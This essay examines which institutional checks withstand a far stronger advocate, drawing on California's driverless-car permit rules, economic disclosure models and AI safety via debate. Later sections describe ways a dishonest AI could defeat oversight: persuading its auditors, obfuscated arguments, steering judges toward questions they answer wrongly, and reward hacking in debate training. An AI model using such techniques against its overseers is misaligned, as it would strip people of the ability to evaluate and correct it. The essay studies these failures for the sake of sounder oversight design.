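# Which institutional checks hold when one side argues far better

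## What it means for a check to depend on argument

A check is any arrangement that can stop, limit or reverse what a powerful party does. Courts, licensing agencies, auditors, spending limits, locked doors and football referees are all checks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the referee to illustrate the idea that nobody should call their own fouls.

Many checks work by hearing arguments. A judge listens to two lawyers, and an agency reads an application and the objections to it. Legal systems rely heavily on such checks because they let people with good reasons change a decision. But a party that argues much better than everyone else may win regardless of the facts. Argument has very little effect on other checks, such as a speed camera or a padlock. The question of how much the quality of argument matters arises in legal theory, the study of regulation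 and, more recently, the oversight of AI.

### Six places to argue about one permit

On April 28, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules for driverless cars. A company needs a deployment permit from the DMV to run these cars commercially on public roads. Argument can enter at six stages between the first draft of the rule and the moment a car stops or keeps driving: writing the rule, finding the facts, applying the test, deciding to act, granting an override, and carrying out the decision.

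Argument over the rule began in April 2025, a year before anyone could apply under it, when the department published a draft. It took comments and revised the text twice. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists the changes. Companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning any switch-off of the autonomous mode, even a routine one. Commenters pressed for a narrower measure, and the department now counts only the cases where a malfunction forces the test driver to take over, saying the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It also agreed to accept a description of how the evidence supports a company's safety case (a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) instead of all the evidence. These changes may well have been improvements, and the department refused other requests. But they affect every later decision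 under the rule, because officials cannot weigh what a company no longer has to report.

The applicant supplies most of the facts. Under the rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company certifies its own test mileage and provides its own collision reports, braking data and safety case. The department starts from this account, though it may ask for more information and consult outside experts.

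Someone then has to apply the test, which is part count and part judgement. A car of ordinary weight must cover at least 100,000 test miles before commercial driverless service. The company must also have done enough testing "to satisfy the department" that its system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". A skilled advocate therefore has much more room to argue about whether a risk is unreasonable than about how many miles a car has driven.

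Deciding to act is a separate step from finding that something is wrong. If a permitted car turns out to be dangerous, the department "may" suspend or revoke the permit, or choose a milder measure such as a smaller fleet or shorter hours. The company can argue for the milder measure. It can also demand a hearing before the department's director or an officer the director picks from the department's staff. An immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime, so the company gains nothing by prolonging the hearing.

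An override is a waiver, exception or reinterpretation that sets a rule aside. For example, a car without a steering wheel must meet the federal safety standards unless the company shows an exemption from the federal road safety agency. The company argues for that exemption before the federal agency, and California's officials take the agency's decision as given. A company under a restriction can also submit data describing how it has fixed the problem, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

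Finally, someone has to stop the car. When the department suspends a permit, it relies on the company to halt its own deployments. Emergency officials can close an area by electronic message, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Police and firefighters can immobilise or move a car themselves only if it carries a system for that purpose. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be stopped. The six stages mostly concern institutional control, but an official who wins at all six still needs a working technical means of stopping the car.

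### Standards, rules, triggers and locks

A standard is a legal test that requires judgement in each case, such as "unreasonable risk" or "drive at a speed reasonable for the conditions". A bright-line rule, such as "do not exceed 65 miles per hour", depends on a fact that is easy to observe and was specified in advance.

The usual legal distinction between rules and standards is slightly different. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to interpret and apply. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter. A tax code is full of rules in the timing sense, yet good tax lawyers still earn their fees by arguing about which rule covers a transaction. Only a rule that is both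 fixed in advance and simple to check leaves little to argue about. Even California's mileage count leaves some room for argument, because the miles must cover the cars' whole "intended operational design domain", which the company itself describes.

An automatic trigger goes further by attaching a consequence to a measured event, with no new decision in between. For example, a library's computer might block a card once a book is thirty days late. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a preset level so that, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, people settle the question while they are calm. California's rules have few such triggers. Even an open federal recall of the driving software only permits the department to suspend the affected cars.

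A physical control uses hardware, power, distance or locks to block an action, whatever anyone believes. The steel bar at the entrance to a low car park stops a tall van however good the driver's reasons are. People can override all of these arrangements, as when a teacher extends a deadline printed in the syllabus or an attendant unbolts the bar.

Giving several people the power to refuse is another way to limit an advocate's influence. Before a rocket launch, every station answers in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. "Nobody has to win the argument," Rosenbacke and colleagues write. But an advocate who wants the launch has to persuade every controller. If the advocate could persuade each of ten controllers 90 percent of the time, and the controllers judged independently, all ten would agree only about 35 percent of the time. The protection disappears if the same argument persuades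 everyone.

### Sensitivity is different from accuracy

The advocacy gap is the difference in how well two sides can argue, with the facts held the same. If two tenants have the same leak, lease and landlord, but one has a sister who is a housing lawyer, the gap may differ between their cases even though the facts don't. Argument sensitivity is how much a check's decision changes when one side argues better and nothing else changes. Let P(F, g) be the chance that a company gets its permit when the facts are F and the gap in its favour is g. The check's sensitivity on those facts is P(F, g) − P(F, 0). A check is argument-insensitive when that difference is zero however large g is at the time of the decision, even if people argued earlier over what the rule should say.

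None of this measures whether the decisions are right. The invented figures below follow 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems through three checks.

| Check | Approved when the sides are matched | Approved when the company argues far better | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 90 safe, 10 unsafe | 97 safe, 53 unsafe | 90%, falling to 72% |
| Mileage rule | 96 safe, 80 unsafe | 96 safe, 80 unsafe | 58% in both cases |
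| Coin toss | 50 safe, 50 unsafe | 50 safe, 50 unsafe | 50% in both cases |

The coin is completely insensitive to argument, but it is useless. The hearing is highly sensitive, yet in this example it is still right more often than the mileage rule after the company brings in its star advocate. The advocate does some good, because seven more safe systems get permits, but 43 more unsafe ones also get them because of the advocate's skill rather than the facts. If the gap in skill were wider and the hearing approved, say, 98 safe and 90 unsafe systems, it would be right only 54 percent of the time and the mileage rule would do better. Whether to prefer an insensitive check therefore depends on how large the gap is and how often the fixed rule is wrong.

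California's actual mileage rule achieves low sensitivity to argument by sacrificing accuracy. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, cites research suggesting that a fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its safety in terms of deaths and injuries. A rough calculation shows why. If cars drive n miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on their death rate is about 3/n. At the 100,000-mile threshold, that bound is 3,000 deaths per 100 million miles, while the rate on American roads is a little over one. So a record without deaths at the threshold cannot rule out that the cars are two thousand times deadlier than human drivers. The threshold does keep out companies that have hardly tested, however well they argue.

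A court, on the other hand, is supposed to respond to argument. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made this the defining feature of courts in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), so on his view a court that ignored argument would no longer be a court. He held that a court guarantees each party the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, and that its decision must then stand up to reason in a way that a vote or a bargain need not. He did not think impartiality set judges apart, since a baseball umpire and a judge of livestock at a country fair must be impartial too.

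Fuller also shows that argument can fail even when both sides argue equally well. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. That crossing may be no different from the others on the line, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people, for example in blasting accidents, than it saved. Two equally good lawyers arguing about one accident will not put that before the judge. Fuller called such problems "polycentric" because each part of the answer changes what the other parts should be.

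### What a strong advocate brings

Better advocacy can mean greater rhetorical skill, better evidence or better command of procedure. Rhetorical skill, the most visible of these, is skill in choosing, ordering and phrasing the points. Gathering evidence costs money. Command of procedure means knowing the forms, the deadlines and the habits of the office. In California, for example, a driverless car application expires if it is still incomplete after a year, even if the car is safe.

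The definition of the advocacy gap holds the facts of the world the same, but the evidence about them can still differ. A company that pays for a favourable study of its car changes what the regulator sees without making the car any safer. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reviews legal scholarship on this point, including the argument that rules about who pays for gathering evidence matter as much as the law itself, since a party that cannot afford the search cannot prove its case. Courts have partial remedies for a lack of evidence, which better prose would do little to fix. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for example, they ask less proof of an injured person when the defendant is better placed to explain what happened.

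Empirical work also separates these components. *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2022) cites studies that link clients' success to a lawyer's use of evidentiary procedures, experience, and familiarity with a particular court, and adds written briefs as another aspect to study. A lawyer's presence alone may also matter. The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur pooled 17 studies covering about 18,000 cases, and in the University of Illinois account of the work, she suggests that having a lawyer present reminds officials that they should apply the law.

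Generative AI has begun to separate these components, because it gives fluent legal prose to people who lack the evidence and the procedural experience. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million American federal civil filings. The share from plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 percent before the release of ChatGPT to 16.94 percent after it. In a smaller sample of these plaintiffs' complaints, those whose wording suggested AI drafting cited more legal authority. Courts nevertheless dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. These results suggest that a complaint can read like a lawyer's work without giving the plaintiff the other benefits of having a lawyer. They do not prove that polish is worthless, because the study infers AI use from style, and AI may have led people to file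 weaker claims that they would not otherwise have filed.

### Persuasion, bribes and threats

A persuaded inspector believes that the system is safe, while a bribed or threatened one may know that it is not. Fuller makes a related point about the demand "Give me that!", which may be a threat or a plea for charity. Only someone who adds "I have a right to it" appeals to a principle that others can test. Deception about identity differs from persuasion, bribery and threats because it misleads officials about who is speaking and how many agree, as when a company files comments under the names of invented citizens.

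The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Prosecutors can pursue bribery, and disclosure rules can expose a false name, but neither helps when an honest official hears a brilliant, lawful case for the wrong answer. Disclosure may not even weaken the case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Lies about the facts are a borderline case. California may suspend a permit if the company submitted misleading information, but a good advocate can do a great deal by choosing which facts to present and emphasize, without saying anything false.

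### Why AI makes the question pressing, and what evidence there is

AI could widen the advocacy gap beyond anything found between human lawyers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations, and they warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Oversight would give it many opportunities to do so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) divides accountability into information about conduct, a debate in which the overseen party justifies itself, and a judgement with consequences, all of which need overseers who can evaluate the system independently. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance assume, without saying so, that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds, and that under an extreme gap separate checks begin to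 fail together because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. The argument is conceptual and concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, but it describes the case in which ten launch controllers are no safer than one.

The evidence on how checks behave comes from several kinds of research, each with its own limits. Formal models can show which assumptions let the better advocate win, but not how large the gaps between real advocates are. Laboratory experiments come closest to measuring argument sensitivity as defined above, because a researcher can give every mock juror the same facts and change only the advocate, though the jurors have nothing at stake. Field studies of courts have real stakes, but strong lawyers may pick strong cases, and *Lawyers, Power, and Strategic Expertise* (2016) criticizes the research for looking mostly at how cases end and very little at how they got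 there. Regulatory files show which passages changed after a company objected, but seldom whether the objection was sound. Experiments with AI persuaders can create wider gaps than any between two people, but so far they have mostly tested online volunteers rather than officials. For fixed rules, automatic triggers and physical controls, the evidence is largely historical. It can show whether they held under pressure and how people got round them, though failures tend to be better documented than successes.

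## Models of contests between unequal advocates

### When silence counts as bad news

In the simplest economic models of advocacy, advocates can withhold evidence but not forge it, and under the right conditions withholding it gains them nothing. Suppose a company holds a certificate showing its system's safety score, a whole number from 1 to 10, with each score equally common. The higher a regulator believes the score to be, the larger the fleet it approves. If the regulator assumed that silent companies had the average score of 5.5, every company with a 6 or better would produce its certificate. The remaining companies would then average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would produce theirs too, followed by the 3s and then the 2s. Only companies with a 1 would have no reason to disclose, so the regulator can safely assume that any silent company has a 1.

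Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981) gave an early version of the argument in *Good News and Bad News*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1986) set out the conditions it requires in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. The judge must be able to verify whatever a party shows, know what the party could have shown and which decision it wants, and draw the harshest conclusion from silence. Under these conditions, the judge learns as much from one interested party as from both. Eloquence plays no role in the model, because a certificate shows the same number whoever presents it.

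A naive judge, who takes the evidence at face value and infers nothing from gaps in it, needs more help. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties does not generally provide that help. For example, two rival manufacturers may both prefer to hide a defect that their products share. Competition works when the parties' interests conflict so sharply that, for every wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and can show the facts that lead to it. The judge then does not need to be suspicious or know much. But that party must hold the evidence, recognise what it means and present it to the judge, so differences in the parties' skill as advocates matter again.

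The sceptical judge is vulnerable too. In the example, a company could not deny having a certificate. Suppose instead that 50 of 100 companies have never tested their systems, and that nobody can prove a lack of testing. The untested companies would score 5.5 on average. The other 50 hold certificates, 5 at each score from 1 to 10. A company with a low score can now hide among the untested. Unravelling stops with the 20 companies that scored 1 to 4 still silent, and the regulator's best estimate for the whole silent group is about 4.6, which is higher than any of those 20 scored. The regulator overrates them despite reasoning correctly, because it cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a score or has none. Companies also have a reason to avoid tests that leave a record.

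A company can also hide a bad result while disclosing it, by placing it deep in a 40,000-page file. The regulator could treat an unreadable file as a failure to disclose, but it would then punish companies whose systems really are complicated. A party with opposing interests helps only if it has the staff to find the result.

Selective production is harder still to detect. A company that runs 20 trials of a useless safety feature, each with a 5 percent chance of a falsely good result, has a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A judge shown only that success will be impressed by it, unless she knows about the other 19 trials and so asks for their results. Detection therefore depends heavily on earlier rules about what companies must record. When California stopped collecting reports of routine disengagements, it could no longer treat a company's omission of them as suspicious.

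### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an advocate who cannot conceal anything can still win most of the time. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and must report the result of an investigation truthfully, but controls how the investigation is designed. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, updates probabilities correctly, and convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

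Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits all of them, because each is only 30 percent likely to be guilty. A perfect investigation would convict exactly 30. The prosecutor does better with an imperfect one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent:

- Guilty and incriminated: 30 × 1 = 30
- Innocent and incriminated: 70 × 3/7 = 30
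- Chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty: 30 / (30 + 30) = 50 percent

Half of the 60 defendants are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that the other half are innocent. The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly (30 guilty and 40 innocent), which is no better than acquitting everyone without looking at the evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

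A more careful reasoner would reach the same 60 convictions, so rationality alone does not protect the judge. Raising the threshold for conviction helps. If the share of guilty defendants is p and the judge requires a probability of guilt of at least c, where c is larger than p, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in at most p/c of cases. With p at 30 percent and c at 90 percent, that is 33 convictions out of 100 cases, about three of them of innocent people.

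It would also help to equip the defence as well as the prosecutor. If either side can order a test that settles every case, the defence can stop the prosecutor from raising the number of convictions above 30, and the prosecutor can stop the defence from lowering it. If the defence can't pay for such a test, the prosecutor can again raise the number above 30. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that lets an applicant design its own safety trials, even when the applicant reports every result honestly.

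### A formula for the help that truth gives

Neither of these models has a measure of skill. A contest function adds one by giving each side's chance of winning in terms of how effectively it argues. Let e1 be the effectiveness of the side that is in the right, e2 the effectiveness of the other side, and t the help that being right gives:

P(true side wins) = t·e1 / (t·e1 + e2)

If t is 1, having the true case gives a side no advantage, and if t is 3, it helps as much as arguing three times as effectively. The figures below illustrate the formula and do not come from any real court or agency.

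| Help from truth (t) | Sides matched | True side outmatched 3 to 1 | Outmatched 9 to 1 | Outmatched 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 30 | 97% | 91% | 77% | 23% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 75% |

The odds of the true side winning are t × e1/e2. With t at 3, moving from matched sides to a 9-to-1 gap in the opponent's favor lowers the true side's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, which is the check's argument sensitivity over that range. With t at 300, perhaps because the dispute is over a number that anyone can look up, the same gap lowers that chance by less than 3 points. But for any fixed t, a large enough gap makes the true side likely to lose, because its odds fall tenfold with every tenfold increase in the opponent's advantage.

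Part of the protection comes from the difficulty of faking evidence. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models a legal process in which parties can fake evidence, but how hard it is to produce depends on how they actually behaved. A factory that filters its waste can easily produce clean water samples, while one that doesn't has to work to fake them. In this model, the process can deter bad behaviour without finding the truth directly, and evidence that nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice even when it exists. However, the protection shrinks as faking gets easier, and a very capable advocate may find almost any evidence easy to produce.

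The gap can also arise between parties who can hire the same lawyers at the same prices. If each side chooses how much to spend and its effectiveness rises in proportion to its spending, the contest function implies that each will spend in proportion to what it has at stake. Suppose a tenant sues over £1,000 and the landlord fears a precedent that would cost £9,000. The landlord will outspend the tenant 9 to 1, and with t at 3, a tenant who is in the right will win only a quarter of the time.

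Procedural rules can reduce the advantage of the more effective side. When t is 3 and the false side has a 9 to 1 advantage in effectiveness, the true side wins 25 percent of the time. If a check counts only the square root of each side's effectiveness, the advantage falls to 3 to 1 and the true side's chance rises to 50 percent. Page limits and equal speaking time may work a little like this. If effectiveness doesn't count at all, the true side wins t/(t + 1) of the time against any opponent. That is 75 percent when t is 3, so the check is argument-insensitive but still wrong in a quarter of cases.

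### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems give opposite answers and take turns making short statements, and a less capable human judge then picks the winner. The method can be read as an attempt to make t very large. The hope for it depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

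The theorem in "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a simple, reliable algorithm whose work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle only easy questions. With one adviser to supply proofs, it can settle any question in the class NP, which contains questions with proofs short enough for it to check. With two opposed debaters who play perfectly over many turns, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with unlimited time and memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

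For example, suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below a million. She must also say how many lie below 500,000, so if her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. By testing whether that number is prime, the judge effectively checks a count that would otherwise have taken a million tests. Two features that courts lack make this possible. One exposed falsehood decides the whole debate, however many good points surround it, and neither debater is assigned a side to defend, so both may give the same honest answer.

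The proof assumes that the debaters are equally able, since both have unlimited computing power and never miss a good move. Outside the theorem, Irving and colleagues say that the debaters must be roughly matched, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other cannot refute. They suggest using the same AI system on both sides, which would equalise the debaters' skill but not the difficulty of their tasks.

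In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had found in practice debates between people. A dishonest debater makes an argument containing a fatal error that nobody can locate. For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no published method can find its factors in any practical time. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. If he challenges the wrong range, he loses, and if he happens to pick the right one, Alice divides it into ten again. Alice needs almost no effort to make the argument, while Bob, even if he is as able as she is, would have to solve an intractable problem to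 refute it.

### What later debate theorems assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption of equal ability. Its protocols let an honest debater with limited computing power beat a liar with unlimited power, provided the honest debater can do the work at all. In the basic version, one debater writes out every step of the reasoning, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge needs to make only a small, fixed number of human judgements, even if the reasoning has a million steps.

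The result also extends to human judges who do not always agree. Suppose one AI system leaves a study out of a review of caffeine and learning because it judges the methods flawed. It must state what share of human raters would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If the other system objects, the protocol puts only that question to raters, and the first system wins if roughly three quarters agree. The number of ratings needed rises with the square of a quantity K, which measures how far a small shift in human answers can move the conclusion. For a delicate chain of reasoning, K can be so large that the protocol saves no human work.

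The theorem replaces the assumption of equal ability with three others. The honest debater must be able to carry out the whole task, both debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and there must be a complete written argument that a patient human could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the last assumption is hard to meet. An AI system may know a short route to an answer when the version a human could check is far too long to write out. The debaters then have to split the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which lets the dishonest debater use obfuscated arguments again. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much work the judge must do, which it calls debate query complexity.

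*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to state how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a question a human can answer. Alice earns points in proportion to the errors she correctly identifies in Bob's figures.

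In the example of the large number, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten, his error falls to about 1 point. Hiding the flaw gains her almost nothing because she can't find it herself.

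When Alice is the liar, this proof assumes that she and Bob are close to equal in ability. Bob must be able to consult Alice's own methods at every step, and he needs more computing power than she has. The bound on his effort includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts she creates at once. This factor is 128 for two parts and about ten billion for ten. The guarantee doesn't cover a lying Alice who is far more capable than Bob. When Alice is honest, the proof shows that she can win against a Bob of any strength, but only if she can answer every part and her argument is "stable".

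In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. A claim that two thirds of studies support has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An argument with ten parts that must all be true has a ρ of 10. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safer than accepting false ones. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny. It is 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate with d rounds of splitting, so with ρ at 4 and five rounds it is 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1. Whether so small a reward would be enough for real training is an empirical question. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem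 that came from the original definition of stability.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. The objection applies to the 2018 proposal but not to the 2023 theorem, which needs the honest debater to be competent but not equal to its opponent. Their alternative uses a single AI system and no opponent. In one version, the conclusion must still hold if a small share of the answers it depends on are wrong, so the checker can test a sample of them. If more than 5 percent of the answers were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one wrong answer about 95 percent of the time. The protocols must also stop the AI system from changing its answers once it learns which ones the checker has chosen. Some protocols hold against a cheating system with unlimited computing power, while others rely on its power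 being limited. None can cover every problem, since an earlier result shows that a checker has no shortcut when the conclusion depends on every answer.

### A judge who is wrong in predictable ways

The debate theorems assume the human answers the final small question correctly, apart from random disagreement. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examined what happens when the human's answers are systematically wrong. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris et al. showed that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a judge's accuracy on the worst questions a debater can reach matters more than average accuracy.

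Debaters help choose the question on which the debate ends. If a judge would answer 99 percent of a million possible final questions correctly, there are still 10,000 that the judge would get wrong, and a liar needs to reach only one of them. In the contest function, t is below 1 for these questions because the truth sounds less plausible than the lie. With t at one third, the honest side wins 25 percent of the time against an equally skilled opponent.

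*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a partial remedy. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may overrule the human's answers on a small share of questions, say 1 percent. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only when her argument would survive that many human errors. It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1 percent should apply to. A person may be wrong on 1 percent of everyday questions, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which that person gets wrong. It is also unclear how to measure the error rate on questions too hard for anyone to mark. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to compare ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams. Another is to raise the allowance for error until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, so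 that the safety margin would depend on how much allowance the system can have and still be useful.

There is already evidence that debaters can steer judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved human judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes hacking the judge as the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the debaters.

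### Several reviewers and one argument

Adding judges to make up for one judge's unreliability helps less when the same arguments mislead them all. Suppose that three reviewers must all approve a system, and that a skilled advocate can persuade each of them to approve an unsafe one 20 percent of the time. All three will approve an unsafe system in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 20 percent if any argument that persuades one persuades the others.

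Even a small overlap in the reviewers' weaknesses makes it much more likely that they all fail. Suppose that in one case out of ten the reviewers all succeed or all fail together, and that in the other nine they judge independently. The chance that all three fail is then 0.1 × 20 percent + 0.9 × 0.8 percent, or about 2.7 percent, more than three times the 0.8 percent for fully independent reviewers. Going from three reviewers to ten lowers it only to 2 percent, because extra reviewers cannot remove the weakness they share. The voting rule also matters, since if two approvals out of three are enough, even fully independent reviewers let through 10.4 percent of unsafe systems.

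AI reviewers seem especially likely to share weaknesses. *SLMJury* (2026) tested AI models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time, and the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time. Three judges of that accuracy making independent mistakes would have reached about 97 percent by majority vote. Carro and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from expanding AI panels from three judges to seven. Discussion among the judges improved accuracy only in panels that mixed different models and personas, and it is unclear from the experiment which of the two helped. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests the problem may be worse when AI systems do safety research, because training removes the mistakes that human reviewers notice and the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely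 to look.

Pieces of evidence within a single argument can also share a weakness. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, by a writer from outside the field, points out that the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate made arguments stable by giving each part several independent pieces of evidence. Ten studies that rely on one faulty dataset look like ten independent pieces of evidence, and the method's designers had acknowledged that asking human judges questions cannot verify independence.

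Rost extends the problem from reviewers to whole institutions, arguing that separate checks fail together when the gap is extreme. Rost evaluates a hypothetical superintelligent authority on six tests: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether they can contest its decisions, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. For an ordinary expert body such as a central bank, these are partly separate safeguards, so a legislature may catch what a court misses. The superintelligent authority has structural failures on four of the six. Better institutional design might repair two of these, scope and resilience, but legitimacy and the power to contest decisions would need new political theory. The analysis is conceptual and does not quantify how much the failures overlap. In the three-reviewer example, though, a wider gap would raise both the 20 percent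 and the share of cases in which the reviewers fail together.

Adding a different type of check can block more unsafe systems than adding another similar reviewer. If two reviewers always fall for the same arguments and approve 20 percent of unsafe systems, a third reviewer with the same weakness leaves that rate at 20 percent. Adding a fixed test instead, one that passes 20 percent of unsafe systems regardless of what anyone says about them, lowers the rate to 4 percent if the test's misses are unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes. The rate returns to 20 percent if the reviewers can waive the test, because an advocate who can persuade them to approve a system can also persuade them to waive the test.

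## The case for deciding before the argument is heard

An official who can waive a test has to decide how much weight to give a persuasive request for a waiver. Suppose only 10 percent of companies' requests are justified, and an ordinary advocate makes a convincing case for 80 percent of the justified requests and 10 percent of the unjustified ones. Out of 100 requests, the official will hear 8 convincing cases for justified waivers and 9 for unjustified ones. A convincing case therefore raises the probability that the waiver is justified from 10 percent to 8/17, or about 47 percent.

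A superb advocate makes a convincing case 95 percent of the time when the waiver is justified and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. The official now hears 9.5 convincing cases for justified waivers and 81 for unjustified ones, so a convincing case raises the probability only to about 10.5 percent. By Bayes' rule, the official should multiply the odds by this ratio:

P(convincing case | justified) / P(convincing case | unjustified)

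The ratio is 8 for the ordinary advocate and about 1.06 for the superb one, who would have sounded almost as good on the wrong side. An official who ignores this difference and grants every request that convinces her will grant 17 requests in 100 from the ordinary advocate and about 90 in 100 from the superb one. Roughly nine in ten of the requests she grants the superb advocate will be unjustified.

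Scott Alexander made the same argument informally in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. He concluded that his feeling of being convinced by an argument about ancient history was no evidence that it was true, and that he should stick with the professors' views.

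This policy also rejects true arguments. An official who refuses every request from the superb advocate turns down the 10 in every 100 that are justified. Alexander concedes that only people without this habit of distrust can discover that something basic is wrong, and he limits his own distrust mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

The arithmetic also supports limiting the discount to evidence that a skilled advocate could produce for the wrong side. Suppose the official can run a brake test herself, and 95 percent of the cars that deserve a waiver pass it, compared with 5 percent of the others. A pass raises the probability that a car deserves a waiver from 10 percent to 68 percent, whoever the advocate is. Without such a test, she has to remember, while listening to a case she cannot fault, that it would have sounded just as good if the car did not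 deserve a waiver. The advocate can also argue that this case is the exception, so it may be easier to settle the policy before anyone makes the case.

### When to listen and when to limit the choice

Refusing to listen is harmful when the advocate knows things that the official doesn't. Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, meaning claims that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased expert in this setting will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies.

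Suppose the right number of cars for a company's fleet is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the company knows it. The company always wants 10 cars more than the right number. If the regulator believed exact claims, the company would add 10 to every figure. The most it can credibly convey is whether the right number is below or above 30, and the regulator then approves 15 or 65 cars. The cut-off must be 30 because a company at that point wants 40 cars, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has nothing to gain by lying.

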